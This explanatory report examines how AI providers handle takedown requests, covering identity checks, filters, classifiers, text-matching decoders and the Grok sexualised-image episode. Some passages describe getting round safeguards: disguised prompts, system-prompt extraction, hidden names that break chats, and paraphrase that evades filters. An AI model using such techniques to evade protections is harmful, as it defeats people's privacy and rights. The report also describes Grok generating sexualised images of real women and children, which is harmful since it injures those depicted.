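An immediate ban spares the judge from working out how long a technical fix takes. It also gives the company a strong reason to buy a licence. But GEMA waited more than a year for the ban, and the appeal could take much longer. If OpenAI replaced its models now and later won the appeal, the work would have been unnecessary.

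The negotiated procedure is probably the best of the three for faults in a filter, because some are much harder to fix than others. One lyric may get through because of a gap that an engineer can close the same day, while another may appear only when users disguise their request. A single deadline would be too long for the first and perhaps too short for the second. But the procedure depends on the judge. Anthropic agreed to it while the publishers' request for an injunction was pending, and the publishers can return to court if they don't like the company's answer. The singer in the earlier example has no such leverage when she sends her first letter to the video service.

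She would gain more from a fixed date if the service had trained a separate model on her voice. The service could delete that model without affecting anyone else, much as Rite Aid could delete its face recognition system. If the service instead uses one general model that can copy any voice from an upload, a deletion order would shut down the whole service, and a court would probably prefer to order the service to block her voice.

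## Checking a request before acting on it

Before a service blocks the singer's voice, it has to confirm that the request comes from her or from someone authorized to act for her. It also has to identify the output she is complaining about, and determine whether its own model produced it and whether the law allows it anyway. Time spent on these checks counts toward the deadlines for removing intimate images and answering erasure requests, so slow checks leave the provider less time to act.

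### Who is asking

Anyone can write a letter in the singer's name. A stranger might do so to stop lawful parodies of her, and a former manager might send a request that she doesn't want. The publisher's claim can also be unclear, since it may control only part of a song or hold the rights in only some countries.

Under the U.S. Senate's NO FAKES bill, most representatives requesting a takedown would have to state under penalty of perjury that they may act for the person they represent. A singer making their own request wouldn't have to swear to anything, and neither would a record company with an exclusive contract. A provider can't verify a statement just by reading it, but it can ask to see the contract.

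Search engines have dealt with similar requests since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice gave people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them have certain pages removed from the search results for their name. According to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), Google requires people to send a document that verifies their identity, but it doesn't have to be a government ID.

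Asking for less proof of identity makes sense because identity documents create their own privacy risk. Someone who complains that a chatbot reveals her address may have to send the company a document with that address on it. Under the GDPR, a company can ask for more proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. A message from a verified social media account may be enough for a well-known singer, but a private person may have no such account and may have to send sensitive documents instead.

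Face scans are riskier still, because the GDPR treats face data used to identify someone as sensitive, and a person can't change her face after a leak the way she could change a password. A recorded video of the singer reading out her request is weak proof, because the service's own tool could make one. The service may have to keep reference photos and recordings for its filter, but it can delete an identity document right after checking it.

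### Finding the output without a web address

Even hosts have trouble finding the material people complain about. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen US online services and senders of copyright notices. The services said the most common weak point in a notice was the location of the material. At one service, staff tried up to six times to find the material, and 7 to 8% of requests concerned something that wasn't on its servers.

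A request about a model has no web address to check, so the requester has to supply other evidence. The publisher should send the exact prompt, the chatbot's full answer, the date and time, and the product version. It should also say whether web search was on and how many attempts it made. Google already asks people for the search queries that lead to a page as well as the page's address, and the CNIL suggests asking people for the prompts that revealed their data.

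A screenshot doesn't prove what a chatbot said, because anyone can edit one. If the provider still has a record of the conversation, it can look up the original answer. Otherwise it has to try to reproduce the answer, and one failed attempt doesn't show that the screenshot is fake. If the chatbot recites a disputed song lyric an average of once in 200 attempts, the provider needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Software can run that many text prompts quickly, but generating 600 videos would be slow and expensive.

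The video service's tool can animate any face or voice that a user uploads, so a single test with the singer's photo and a recording of her voice should settle whether it can copy her. It's harder to establish whether the clip she found came from this service or a competitor's. If it came from a competitor's, a block here would prevent new clips from this service but wouldn't stop the person who made the first one.

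### Exceptions and mistaken identity

A reviewer can watch a hosted clip to decide whether it is a parody, but has no clip to check when the singer asks for a block on all future ones. The same few seconds of video might be satire on a comedy site and deception in an advertisement. The good-faith statement in the NO FAKES bill wouldn't help much, because the singer can honestly rule out the exemptions for a clip she has seen, but not for every clip that someone might make.

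The bill's exemptions for uses such as news and parody wouldn't apply to sexually explicit clips, so a reviewer could skip that part of the check.

The provider also has to consider people who share the singer's name or look like her. If her name is Anna Schmidt, a filter that rejects the name will also reject a birthday video for another Anna Schmidt. A face filter could stop a lookalike from using her own photo. The bill would excuse a "purely coincidental" resemblance, but only if the complainant isn't publicly known or their voice or likeness has no commercial value. A famous singer could therefore have a claim over an accidental resemblance, which gives providers a reason to make their filters too broad.

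Companies can also be too quick to refuse. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), its review of erasure requests, reports that more than a dozen authorities found problems with how organisations used the GDPR's exceptions. Some applied exceptions without looking at the individual case. Some online publishers cited freedom of expression when refusing to delete personal data but had no record of weighing it against privacy. The review recommends involving legal or compliance staff in refusals, which may be slower but should make decisions more consistent.

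### How often requests are faulty

The most detailed evidence comes from copyright notices. Urban and colleagues randomly sampled 1,826 requests from a set of more than 108 million, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search over six months in 2013. They and a team of law students examined each one by hand. About one in 25 targeted something that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work. For example, one request about a song by Usher pointed to a film called *House of Usher*.

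Of the requests, 28.4% raised questions about their validity, such as whether they identified the work clearly enough or whether fair use might apply. This figure isn't an error rate, since a request can raise a fair use question and still be correct. But the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when they couldn't see the targeted material, which happened in 26% of cases. Google helped fund the research, though the researchers say it had no influence on the methods or results.

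A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Of these requests, 70.2% raised questions about validity. One person sent more than half of the sample, all probably invalid, and without those requests the share falls to 36.8%. Karaganis said that human senders were on average even worse than automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. This matters for generative models because many requests about faces and voices will come from individuals who have never sent one before.

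A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that requests are accurate. TorrentFreak reports that Google was acting on 97.5% of copyright requests at the time, so it must have granted most of the questionable ones. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million links that copyright owners asked it to remove from Bing in the first half of 2026, although that figure excludes requests that failed a preliminary check. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google's search engine processed more than five billion requests in 2025. That is about 14 million a day, so people can check only a tiny share of them.

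Forms that anyone can use attract more abuse. Google's *Transparency Report* says this of YouTube's copyright form and adds that a dedicated team asks for more information or refuses requests when necessary. In early 2021, YouTube classified 8.6% of the claims made through the form as abusive and another 6.5% as invalid, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. For 2025, YouTube put likely false claims of ownership at more than 6%. A form for reporting digital replicas would also have to be open to everyone.

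These figures all concern requests that companies shouldn't have granted. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021), a list of research on the subject, notes the lack of similar data on companies that ignore valid requests. The figures therefore don't show that providers err mainly by removing too much.

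### How long the checks take

Bertram and colleagues, who worked at Google, analysed 3.2 million web addresses that about 500,000 people asked the company to remove from search results between May 2014 and May 2019. At least one person reviewed every request. In the first two months, the median time to a decision was 85 days, because reviewers were still working out how to apply the court's criteria. From January 2017, the median was six days.

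Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives more recent response times for notices about all kinds of illegal content, including copyright infringement and defamation.

| Requests | Handled without human involvement | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be forgotten, first two months | None | 85 days |
| Right to be forgotten, from January 2017 | None | 6 days |
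| YouTube, January–June 2025 | 30% of 741,820 notices | Under 1 day |
| Google Maps, January–June 2025 | 66% of 935,387 notices | Under 1 day |
| Google Play, January–June 2025 | None of 2,263 notices | 2 days |

The six-day median is probably the best guide for requests about a person's likeness or data, since Google's reviewers had to check who was asking and weigh privacy against the public interest. But half of their decisions took longer, and they didn't have to reproduce an output. Providers that haven't written any criteria yet risk delays closer to the 85-day figure. A provider that slow would miss the GDPR's one-month deadline for most requests unless it could justify an extension.

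An official order doesn't always lead to a faster response. YouTube received 36 removal orders from EU authorities in the first half of 2025 and took a median of 17 days to deal with them. The sample is small, but it suggests a provider may still need time for its own legal review after an authority has considered the material.

Google's reviewers agreed to remove only 44.5% of the web addresses. They granted 96.8% of requests about personal information such as home addresses, but only 3.4% of those about political content. The singer's request about her address would therefore have been an easy case, while a politician's request to hide criticism would usually have failed. These are Google's own decisions, so they don't prove what the law requires. Google rejected 25.8% of requests from 2016 onwards because of mistakes by the requester, such as an incomplete web address.

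Human reviewers can also miss fake evidence at first. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show his acquittal, and reviewers removed 150 web addresses from the search results. He later asked Google to remove pages about another conviction, this one for forging court documents about that acquittal. The reviewers rechecked his evidence, concluded that it was fake and restored all 150 addresses.

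The number of requests can also rise quickly. Polskie Radio reports that people in Poland sent Google nearly 24,200 right-to-be-forgotten requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 a year earlier, and that Google approved about half. A provider with just enough reviewers one year may therefore be badly understaffed the next.

### Penalties and counter-notices

A sworn statement adds only a few minutes to a request. Penalties for false requests add no time, and they can discourage such requests if people expect enforcement. Under the DMCA, the victim of a false notice has to prove losses, and several services told Urban and colleagues that suing wasn't worthwhile.

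The NO FAKES bill would make anyone who knowingly misrepresented something in a notice or counter-notice liable for $25,000 per notice, or for the victim's losses and legal costs if those were higher. Sending a notice without considering in good faith whether an exemption applied would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The bill would also limit what a platform owed for wrongly rejecting a notice. If the platform had registered an agent and reasonably believed that the clip wasn't a digital replica, it would owe only actual losses.

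But these penalties probably wouldn't cover a false request to stop a general-purpose model from imitating someone in any of its output. They apply only to notices sent under the bill, and such a request isn't one.

A counter-notice lets the person who posted a clip contest its removal. Open internet groups criticised earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act for giving users no formal way to do this, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Under the current text, the counter-notice would have to be notarised and explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. The poster would then have to wait at least 14 days before the clip could be restored, but this wait would not delay the removal itself.

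Few people file counter-notices under the DMCA. Only one of the companies and rights holders that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful a year. Many users know little about copyright and are afraid of being sued. To file a counter-notice, they also have to give their name and address to the person who complained. One service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had filed complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. A low number of counter-notices is therefore poor evidence that removals are correct.

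Some services allow a response before removal. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* lets a copyright owner give the uploader seven days to act first. Seven days is reasonable for a lyric video but would be far too long for an intimate image.

When a takedown request targets a model, there may be nobody to notify. If a video service blocks a singer's voice, the people affected are users who haven't made their clips yet. They may see only a vague refusal and assume that the tool is broken. The service could instead tell them that it has blocked a particular person's voice at someone's request, and link to a form where they can object. This wouldn't delay the block, but someone would have to read the objections.

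### Why a wrongful block does more damage

Suppose a politician persuades the video service to block every clip that shows him, and that users had been making 100 lawful satirical clips of him a day. A website that wrongly removes one of those clips affects only that clip, and its maker can post it elsewhere. If the service wrongly blocks clips of him for 14 days, it prevents 1,400 clips from being made, and lifting the block afterwards doesn't recover them.

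The scale of the mistake also depends on how the service identifies him. Blocking his name affects everyone who shares it, and in a chatbot it could stop users from getting ordinary news about him. Blocking one prompt or uploaded photo affects far fewer people.

Waiting also does harm, since users can make more clips of the singer every day that the service spends checking her identity. The service can limit both kinds of harm by demanding more evidence for broader blocks. After a brief look, it could block the particular prompt or upload she reported, and block her face and voice everywhere only after a reviewer has confirmed who she is and considered the exceptions. If the clips are sexual, it has good reason to start with the broader block, because little lawful speech is at risk. It should also record who asked for each block and on what evidence, so that it can lift the block if the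 evidence turns out to be false, as with the forged acquittal.

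## Blocking outputs

Once a provider has checked a request, its quickest option is usually an output-side fix, meaning a filter, block or instruction around the model that stops certain outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. There are five main types. The times in the table are rough estimates for adding one person or work to a tool the provider already runs, excluding testing.

| Fix | What it inspects | What it does | Likely time |
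|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Nothing by itself, since the model processes it along with the user's prompt | Makes a refusal more likely | Minutes |
| Blocklist of names or prompts | The wording of prompts and answers | Refuses the prompt or cuts off the answer | Minutes |
| Classifier | The meaning of a prompt or output | Blocks anything that scores above a threshold | Hours to weeks, depending on whether it needs new training examples |
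| Face and voice matching | Uploads and finished clips | Blocks clips that resemble a registered person | Minutes to hours, once the service has good samples |
| Text filter | The latest words of an answer | Excludes any word that would complete a protected sequence | Minutes, once the provider has the text |

Building one of these tools from scratch takes longer, perhaps a day for a simple blocklist and months for a reliable face and voice matcher.

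### Instructions to the model

Most chatbots work from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's first message. The provider can add an instruction not to recite song lyrics, and the change applies to every new conversation. The developers of DBRX, an open-weight model from 2024, instructed it not to provide lyrics, poems or news articles and to refer users to a website or shop instead.

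An instruction not to reproduce a lyric makes the model less likely to output it but doesn't rule it out, because the model processes the instruction together with everything else in the conversation and no separate program enforces it. Users who disguise what they want may still get the lyric.

Providers also shouldn't include the singer's home address in an instruction never to reveal it, because users sometimes get chatbots to repeat their instructions. A general rule against giving out private addresses avoids this.

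### Blocking names

A blocklist is more predictable because an ordinary program searches prompts or answers for the listed words and finds them every time. But it can't distinguish between people with the same name.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased what it had written and displayed an error message. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Spelling Mayer's name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it didn't get around the block, which suggests that the filter checked answers as well as prompts.

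Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and may have created the name filter then.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block but didn't explain the others. Ars Technica thinks they probably resulted from complaints about false statements, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation. Techdirt suspects that OpenAI handled at least one deletion request by simply blocking the person's name. Complaints didn't always lead to a block, since ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, a radio host who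 had sued OpenAI for defamation.

The filter affected many people who had never complained. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also gave people a way to interfere with other users' chats. One engineer showed that a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image could end a conversation, and Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading its pages.

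The filter did not cover OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so the blocked names worked normally there. A provider that receives a takedown request should therefore check every product that uses the model, not only the one the person complained about.

A name filter also fails when users describe someone without naming them. Even if the video service blocked the singer's name, users could still ask for the lead singer of her band or upload her photo. The same problem arises with fictional characters, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* mentions tests of image generators that use prompts without explicit names.

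Name filters are a particularly poor remedy for a single wrong fact, such as the birth date in noyb's Austrian complaint. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. Blocking his name would also have blocked every accurate answer about his work.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts material into categories. It might estimate the probability that a prompt is a request for protected text, and the provider blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Because it doesn't depend on exact words, a classifier can catch a request for the publisher's lyric that never mentions the title. Other classifiers check the finished answer, image or clip.

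A third approach is to examine a model's internal activity before it begins to answer. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *CopyShield* (2026). They trained the model to memorise five out-of-copyright novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, and then trained a small classifier on 800 examples. The classifier caught 87% of the prompts it was meant to block. When given the text preceding a passage, the model copied an average of 26% of the passage word for word without the classifier and 3% with it.

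But the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the books as a subject. It refused 84% of questions that asked for an account of events in the novels. The researchers wanted it to block answers that retold the text too closely, but when the model answered these questions without the classifier, their automatic check flagged only 5% of the answers. The classifier also refused 16% of simple factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is.

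On its training task, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.3% of harmless text. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts seek protected text. A classifier with these error rates would correctly block 87 of them and wrongly block about 11,300 other prompts. It would probably do better on prompts unrelated to novels, but a provider would need far fewer false alarms before using it on a popular chatbot.

Personal data may be easier to detect, because addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats. The CNIL suggests using named entity recognition, software that finds names, places and similar items in a text, and replacing the personal details before the user sees the answer. This could protect the singer's address without a list of people who have complained, and it would also protect people who never complain. The filter would still have to distinguish her home address from that of a concert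 hall.

### Matching faces and voices

To block the singer's likeness, the video service needs to recognise her in material that is new to it. It can use the same kind of encoder that makes copying possible. The encoder turns a face or voice into a list of numbers, and the service stores the lists for a few good photos and recordings of her. When a user uploads a photo or audio clip, the service computes its list and blocks the upload if that list is close enough to a stored one.

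Checking uploads lets the service block a clip before using computing power to generate it. The service should also check finished clips, because a user may have described the singer in words or combined several photos. For a video, it should test several frames, since her face may be visible in only some of them.

As with perceptual hashing, a looser threshold catches more copies but also more unrelated material, here other people's faces. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in 100,000 for the singer. If she is the only person on the list, almost nobody will notice. If 10,000 people register, the service compares every upload with all of them, and about one upload in ten will match somebody by mistake. A system that works well for a few celebrities may therefore become unusable when everyone has the right to register.

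A stricter threshold reduces these errors, but it misses more pictures of the singer in heavy make-up, in poor light or at a much younger age. Sound effects can similarly hide a voice. The service also needs exceptions for clips she has approved, including her own.

### How a text filter works

The publisher's lyric is much easier to block, because the provider can compare the chatbot's words with the original. In MemFree decoding, a program makes this comparison as the chatbot writes.

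The provider first divides the lyric into overlapping sequences of *n* words and stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact index that starts as a long row of zeros. For each sequence, the program uses several formulas to calculate positions in the row and changes the digits there to ones. To look up a new sequence, it calculates the positions the same way. If any of the digits there is a zero, the sequence isn't in the index. If they are all ones, the sequence almost certainly is, although other sequences may have set those digits by coincidence.

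A Bloom filter never misses a sequence that the provider has stored, but it occasionally blocks a harmless one. With about 14 bits per stored sequence, it wrongly blocks roughly one in 1,000 harmless sequences it checks. A lyric of 300 words has 297 four-word sequences, so its index takes up about 530 bytes. An index for a million such songs would take up about 530 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

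The program then repeats four steps:

1. The model calculates the probability of every possible next word.
2. The program adds the likeliest word to the last *n* − 1 words of the answer and looks up the result.
3. If the sequence is in the index, the program excludes that word and tries the next likeliest.
4. If it isn't, the word goes into the answer.

Suppose the lyric contains the invented line "Paper lanterns hum above the empty harbour tonight", and *n* is four. The chatbot has already written "Paper lanterns hum". (Real systems usually work with tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.)

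| Likeliest next word | Sequence the program looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above | paper lanterns hum above | In the index, so the model's second choice, "over", replaces it |
| the | lanterns hum over the | Allowed |
| empty | hum over the empty | Allowed |
| harbour | over the empty harbour | Allowed |
| tonight | the empty harbour tonight | In the index, so "at" replaces it |

The chatbot might finish with "Paper lanterns hum over the empty harbour at night". No four-word sequence matches the original, but six of the original's eight words remain in the same order, and anyone who knows the song would recognise the line. After the first substitution, the filter had nothing to block for the next three words.

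A smaller *n* would catch more of the line but would also block common phrases that happen to appear in a song, while a larger *n* would let longer quotations through. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot blocks exact matches longer than 150 characters. That limit would probably miss the 15 protected words from Grönemeyer's "Männer".

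Undoing a block takes a little more work than adding one. The provider can't erase one lyric from an ordinary Bloom filter, because several sequences can share the same bits and clearing them could unblock other texts. If the publisher turns out not to own the song, the provider has to rebuild the filter from the remaining texts, so it needs to keep them.

### CoTaEval, the first comparison

In 2024, Wei and colleagues published CoTaEval, which Alshehyari and colleagues describe as the first systematic benchmark of copyright takedown for language models. It measures whether a method stops a model from reproducing a text. It also measures whether the model can still provide the facts in that text, since copyright doesn't protect facts, and whether it remains useful in general and runs at a reasonable speed.

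The researchers gave two Meta chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, the openings of 1,000 news articles and 500 book passages. They compared what the models wrote next with the originals, using eight measures of similarity. They then asked the models questions about the news articles and requested summaries of book chapters.

In one test, the smaller model was trained further on the news articles so that it would memorise them. The comparison covered eight methods, four of which were forms of machine unlearning, which alters the model's weights.

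| Method | Success in avoiding similarity | Facts retained | General usefulness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Text filter (MemFree) | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| Random changes to word probabilities | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| Steering away from a retrieved text (R-CAD) | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
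| Four unlearning methods | 30.3–66.2% | 16.9–28.3 | 1.5–3.3 | 1.00 |

The first column shows how often a method beat another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen passage and similarity measure, not the share of copies it blocked. The facts score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The usefulness score comes from MT-Bench, a test that rates a chatbot's answers out of ten.

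R-CAD looks up the protected article, calculates the next word with and without the article in the prompt, and lowers the probability of words that the article makes more likely. Doing the calculation twice nearly halves the speed. The method's facts score in the table is also misleadingly high, because the method turns off when it finds no closely related article. When the researchers made it retrieve the right article every time, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

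In another test, the prompt contained the whole protected text, as it might when a chatbot fetches a lyric from the web. On news articles, an instruction raised the smaller model's success rate from 25.4% to 59.1%, but the larger model's only from 15.9% to 28.4%. The text filter's success rate was 62.8% with the larger model and 45.7% with the smaller one. The results for books followed a similar pattern.

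The wording of the instruction mattered too. The researchers tried six instructions, and the one from Microsoft's Bing Chat worked best for the Llama models. On DBRX, it did slightly worse than no instruction, while DBRX's own instruction raised the success rate from 28.2% to 38.3%. A provider that changes its model therefore can't assume the same instruction will still work.

No method did well on everything. Instructions and the text filter reduced copying on average but still let some long passages through almost unchanged. The filter often produced a misspelling or an extra space in place of a blocked word, which avoided an exact match without meaningfully changing the text.

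### Results from 2025 and 2026

CoTaEval's models date from 2023, and newer methods have largely solved the problem of long exact quotations. BloomScrub, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses a Bloom filter to find quotations after the model finishes its answer. A second model then rewrites the answer to remove them, and the two steps repeat until no long quotation is left. If several attempts fail, the system can refuse to answer.

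The researchers tested BloomScrub on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. Without protection, the longest match with the original text was 542 characters. Giving the model an instruction didn't shorten it. The MemFree text filter reduced it to 73 characters and BloomScrub to 54, with almost no loss of factual knowledge. About 11% of BloomScrub's answers still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, but many of these included long names that the model couldn't reasonably rewrite. With refusals switched on, no answers contained a quotation that long.

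The disadvantage is delay. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, but BloomScrub needs the whole answer first and then time to rewrite it. A provider could limit the delay by rewriting only the answers in which the filter finds a match.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a list of protected works. It combines a powerful model's probabilities for each word with those of a much smaller model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Suppose the powerful model gives "above" a probability of 0.99 and "over" 0.01, while the small one gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the method multiplies the two probabilities for each word, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives "above" a probability of about 0.83.

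Over 50 words, a seemingly small drop in the chance of copying each word cuts the chance of an exact copy from about six in ten to about one in 10,000. One method combines a small model with a more powerful one and adjusts their weights at every word, relying more on the small model when the prompt resembles something the powerful one has memorised.

Researchers tested several methods on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using six pairs of models. They aimed to remove at least 75% of the difference in copying between each pair's powerful and small models. Instructing the models not to copy never met this target, but these models hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The MemFree filter met it with only one pair. With Llama 3.1 70B, a new method met the target and got 53% of facts right in short biographies, compared with 37% for MemFree. The new method ran about 10% slower than the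 unprotected model, while MemFree added 0.005 seconds before the first word and otherwise caused no measurable slowdown.

Anchored Decoding can protect works whose owners have never sent a request. It is less suitable for answering a single complaint, because it limits how far the combined model can depart from the small model but doesn't guarantee that a specific lyric will never appear.

### Paraphrase and translation

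None of these methods reliably blocks a close paraphrase. "Tonight, lights made of paper are murmuring over a deserted port" has the same content as the invented lyric but shares no four-word sequence with it. A French translation might share no words with it, even though copyright generally covers translations. CoTaEval found that every method it tested let through some text with a very similar meaning, and Alshehyari and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in September 2026.

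Comparing meanings instead of words would catch more paraphrases, but it would also catch reviews, summaries and other songs about harbours at night. A provider would then have to decide how similar is too similar, a legal question that courts usually settle case by case. The practical solution for the publisher may be to accept an exact-match filter and report any paraphrase close enough to matter.

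### Keeping a record of people who want to be forgotten

A filter that relies on a list of people who have complained puts those people at some risk, since a stalker or a journalist might want the list. The CNIL treats such a list as a fallback for cases where general rules don't work, and expects the company to keep it secure.

Even if a blocklist is kept secure, the filter's behaviour can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about thousands of minor celebrities but refuses to discuss one, users can guess that she complained. The CNIL asks companies to assess this risk before using a list. In the ChatGPT case, people on Reddit and other social media compiled a list of blocked names by testing them, so anyone who had quietly asked OpenAI for privacy could have ended up in the news.

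A provider can make a stolen list less useful by storing codes computed from the names, although a thief could compute the codes for likely names and compare them. This doesn't work for face and voice matching, because no two photos of the singer are identical and each would produce a different code. She has to decide whether stopping the clips is worth letting the service keep a numerical description of her face.

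### Why a block may not count as erasure

A working block can fully resolve a complaint about a likeness, because the singer objects to the clips rather than the model's weights. It can also resolve a copyright complaint if the publisher only wants the chatbot to stop reciting the lyric, but it can't resolve one like GEMA's, which also concerned copies in the model.

People who request erasure want their data deleted. Even where the CNIL accepts filters, it notes that they work "without deleting data from the model itself". If the weights contain the singer's address, it remains available to anyone who can use the model without the filter, including the provider's staff and perhaps its API customers. A later update could also remove the filter by accident.

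A complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, tests whether hiding false information is enough to meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. noyb wants the authorities to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and train the model further to eliminate inaccurate results. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, argues that companies can't hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally.

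The argument is strongest if the model has stored the false story. If ChatGPT instead made it up while answering, blocking the output could be the most OpenAI can offer without retraining. Ireland's data protection authority has taken over the case, which noyb still listed as pending in early 2026.

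## How quickly companies have acted

A provider that already runs a filter can often add a person or a work to it within hours. In disputes over three well-known generators, the companies took from less than a day to about six weeks to restrict an output, and several of the restrictions still let some of the prohibited material through. These cases involved film studios, famous families and an international scandal, so they aren't representative. The press rarely covers complaints that companies ignore or quietly resolve the same day.

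### Grok's edited photos

X users can ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for editing photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

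X first responded by warning users through its safety account at the start of January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The tool stayed available. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. The same day, a woman posted "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself.

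X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January (some outlets give the 9th). This reduced the number of images, but Futurism notes that paying users could still generate images undressing anyone they chose. Over the next few days, Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans and Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users from making edits that showed real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That was 14 days after the surge began and nine days after the woman's post. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that several reports suggested the block wasn't working yet. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block didn't cover Grok's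 own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct web address.

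Five months later, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Some may have been older than the block, so this doesn't prove that the block failed.

### What each hour of delay added

The CCDH's estimate of about three million sexualised images comes from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, the group classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images and got 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

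Over those 11 days (264 hours), the average was about 11,400 sexualised images an hour. The table applies that rate to three periods close to legal deadlines: India's three hours for official orders, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48 hours and the GDPR's one month.

| Delay | Sexualised images at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | About 34,000 |
| 48 hours | About 546,000 |
| 30 days | About 8.2 million |

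These figures cover the whole service during a peak. The 30-day figure is the least realistic, because it depends on the surge lasting a month. In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok produced only about 1,400 images of any kind an hour. Even if all of them had been sexualised, 30 days at that rate would have added about a million.

With a sample this large, chance would normally shift the three-million estimate by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition matters more. The CCDH counted people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It didn't consider consent, so Musk's picture of himself would count. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. Chance alone could put the real number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

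Two other counts are lower. Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day. At that rate, Grok would have added about 320,000 images during a 48-hour delay.

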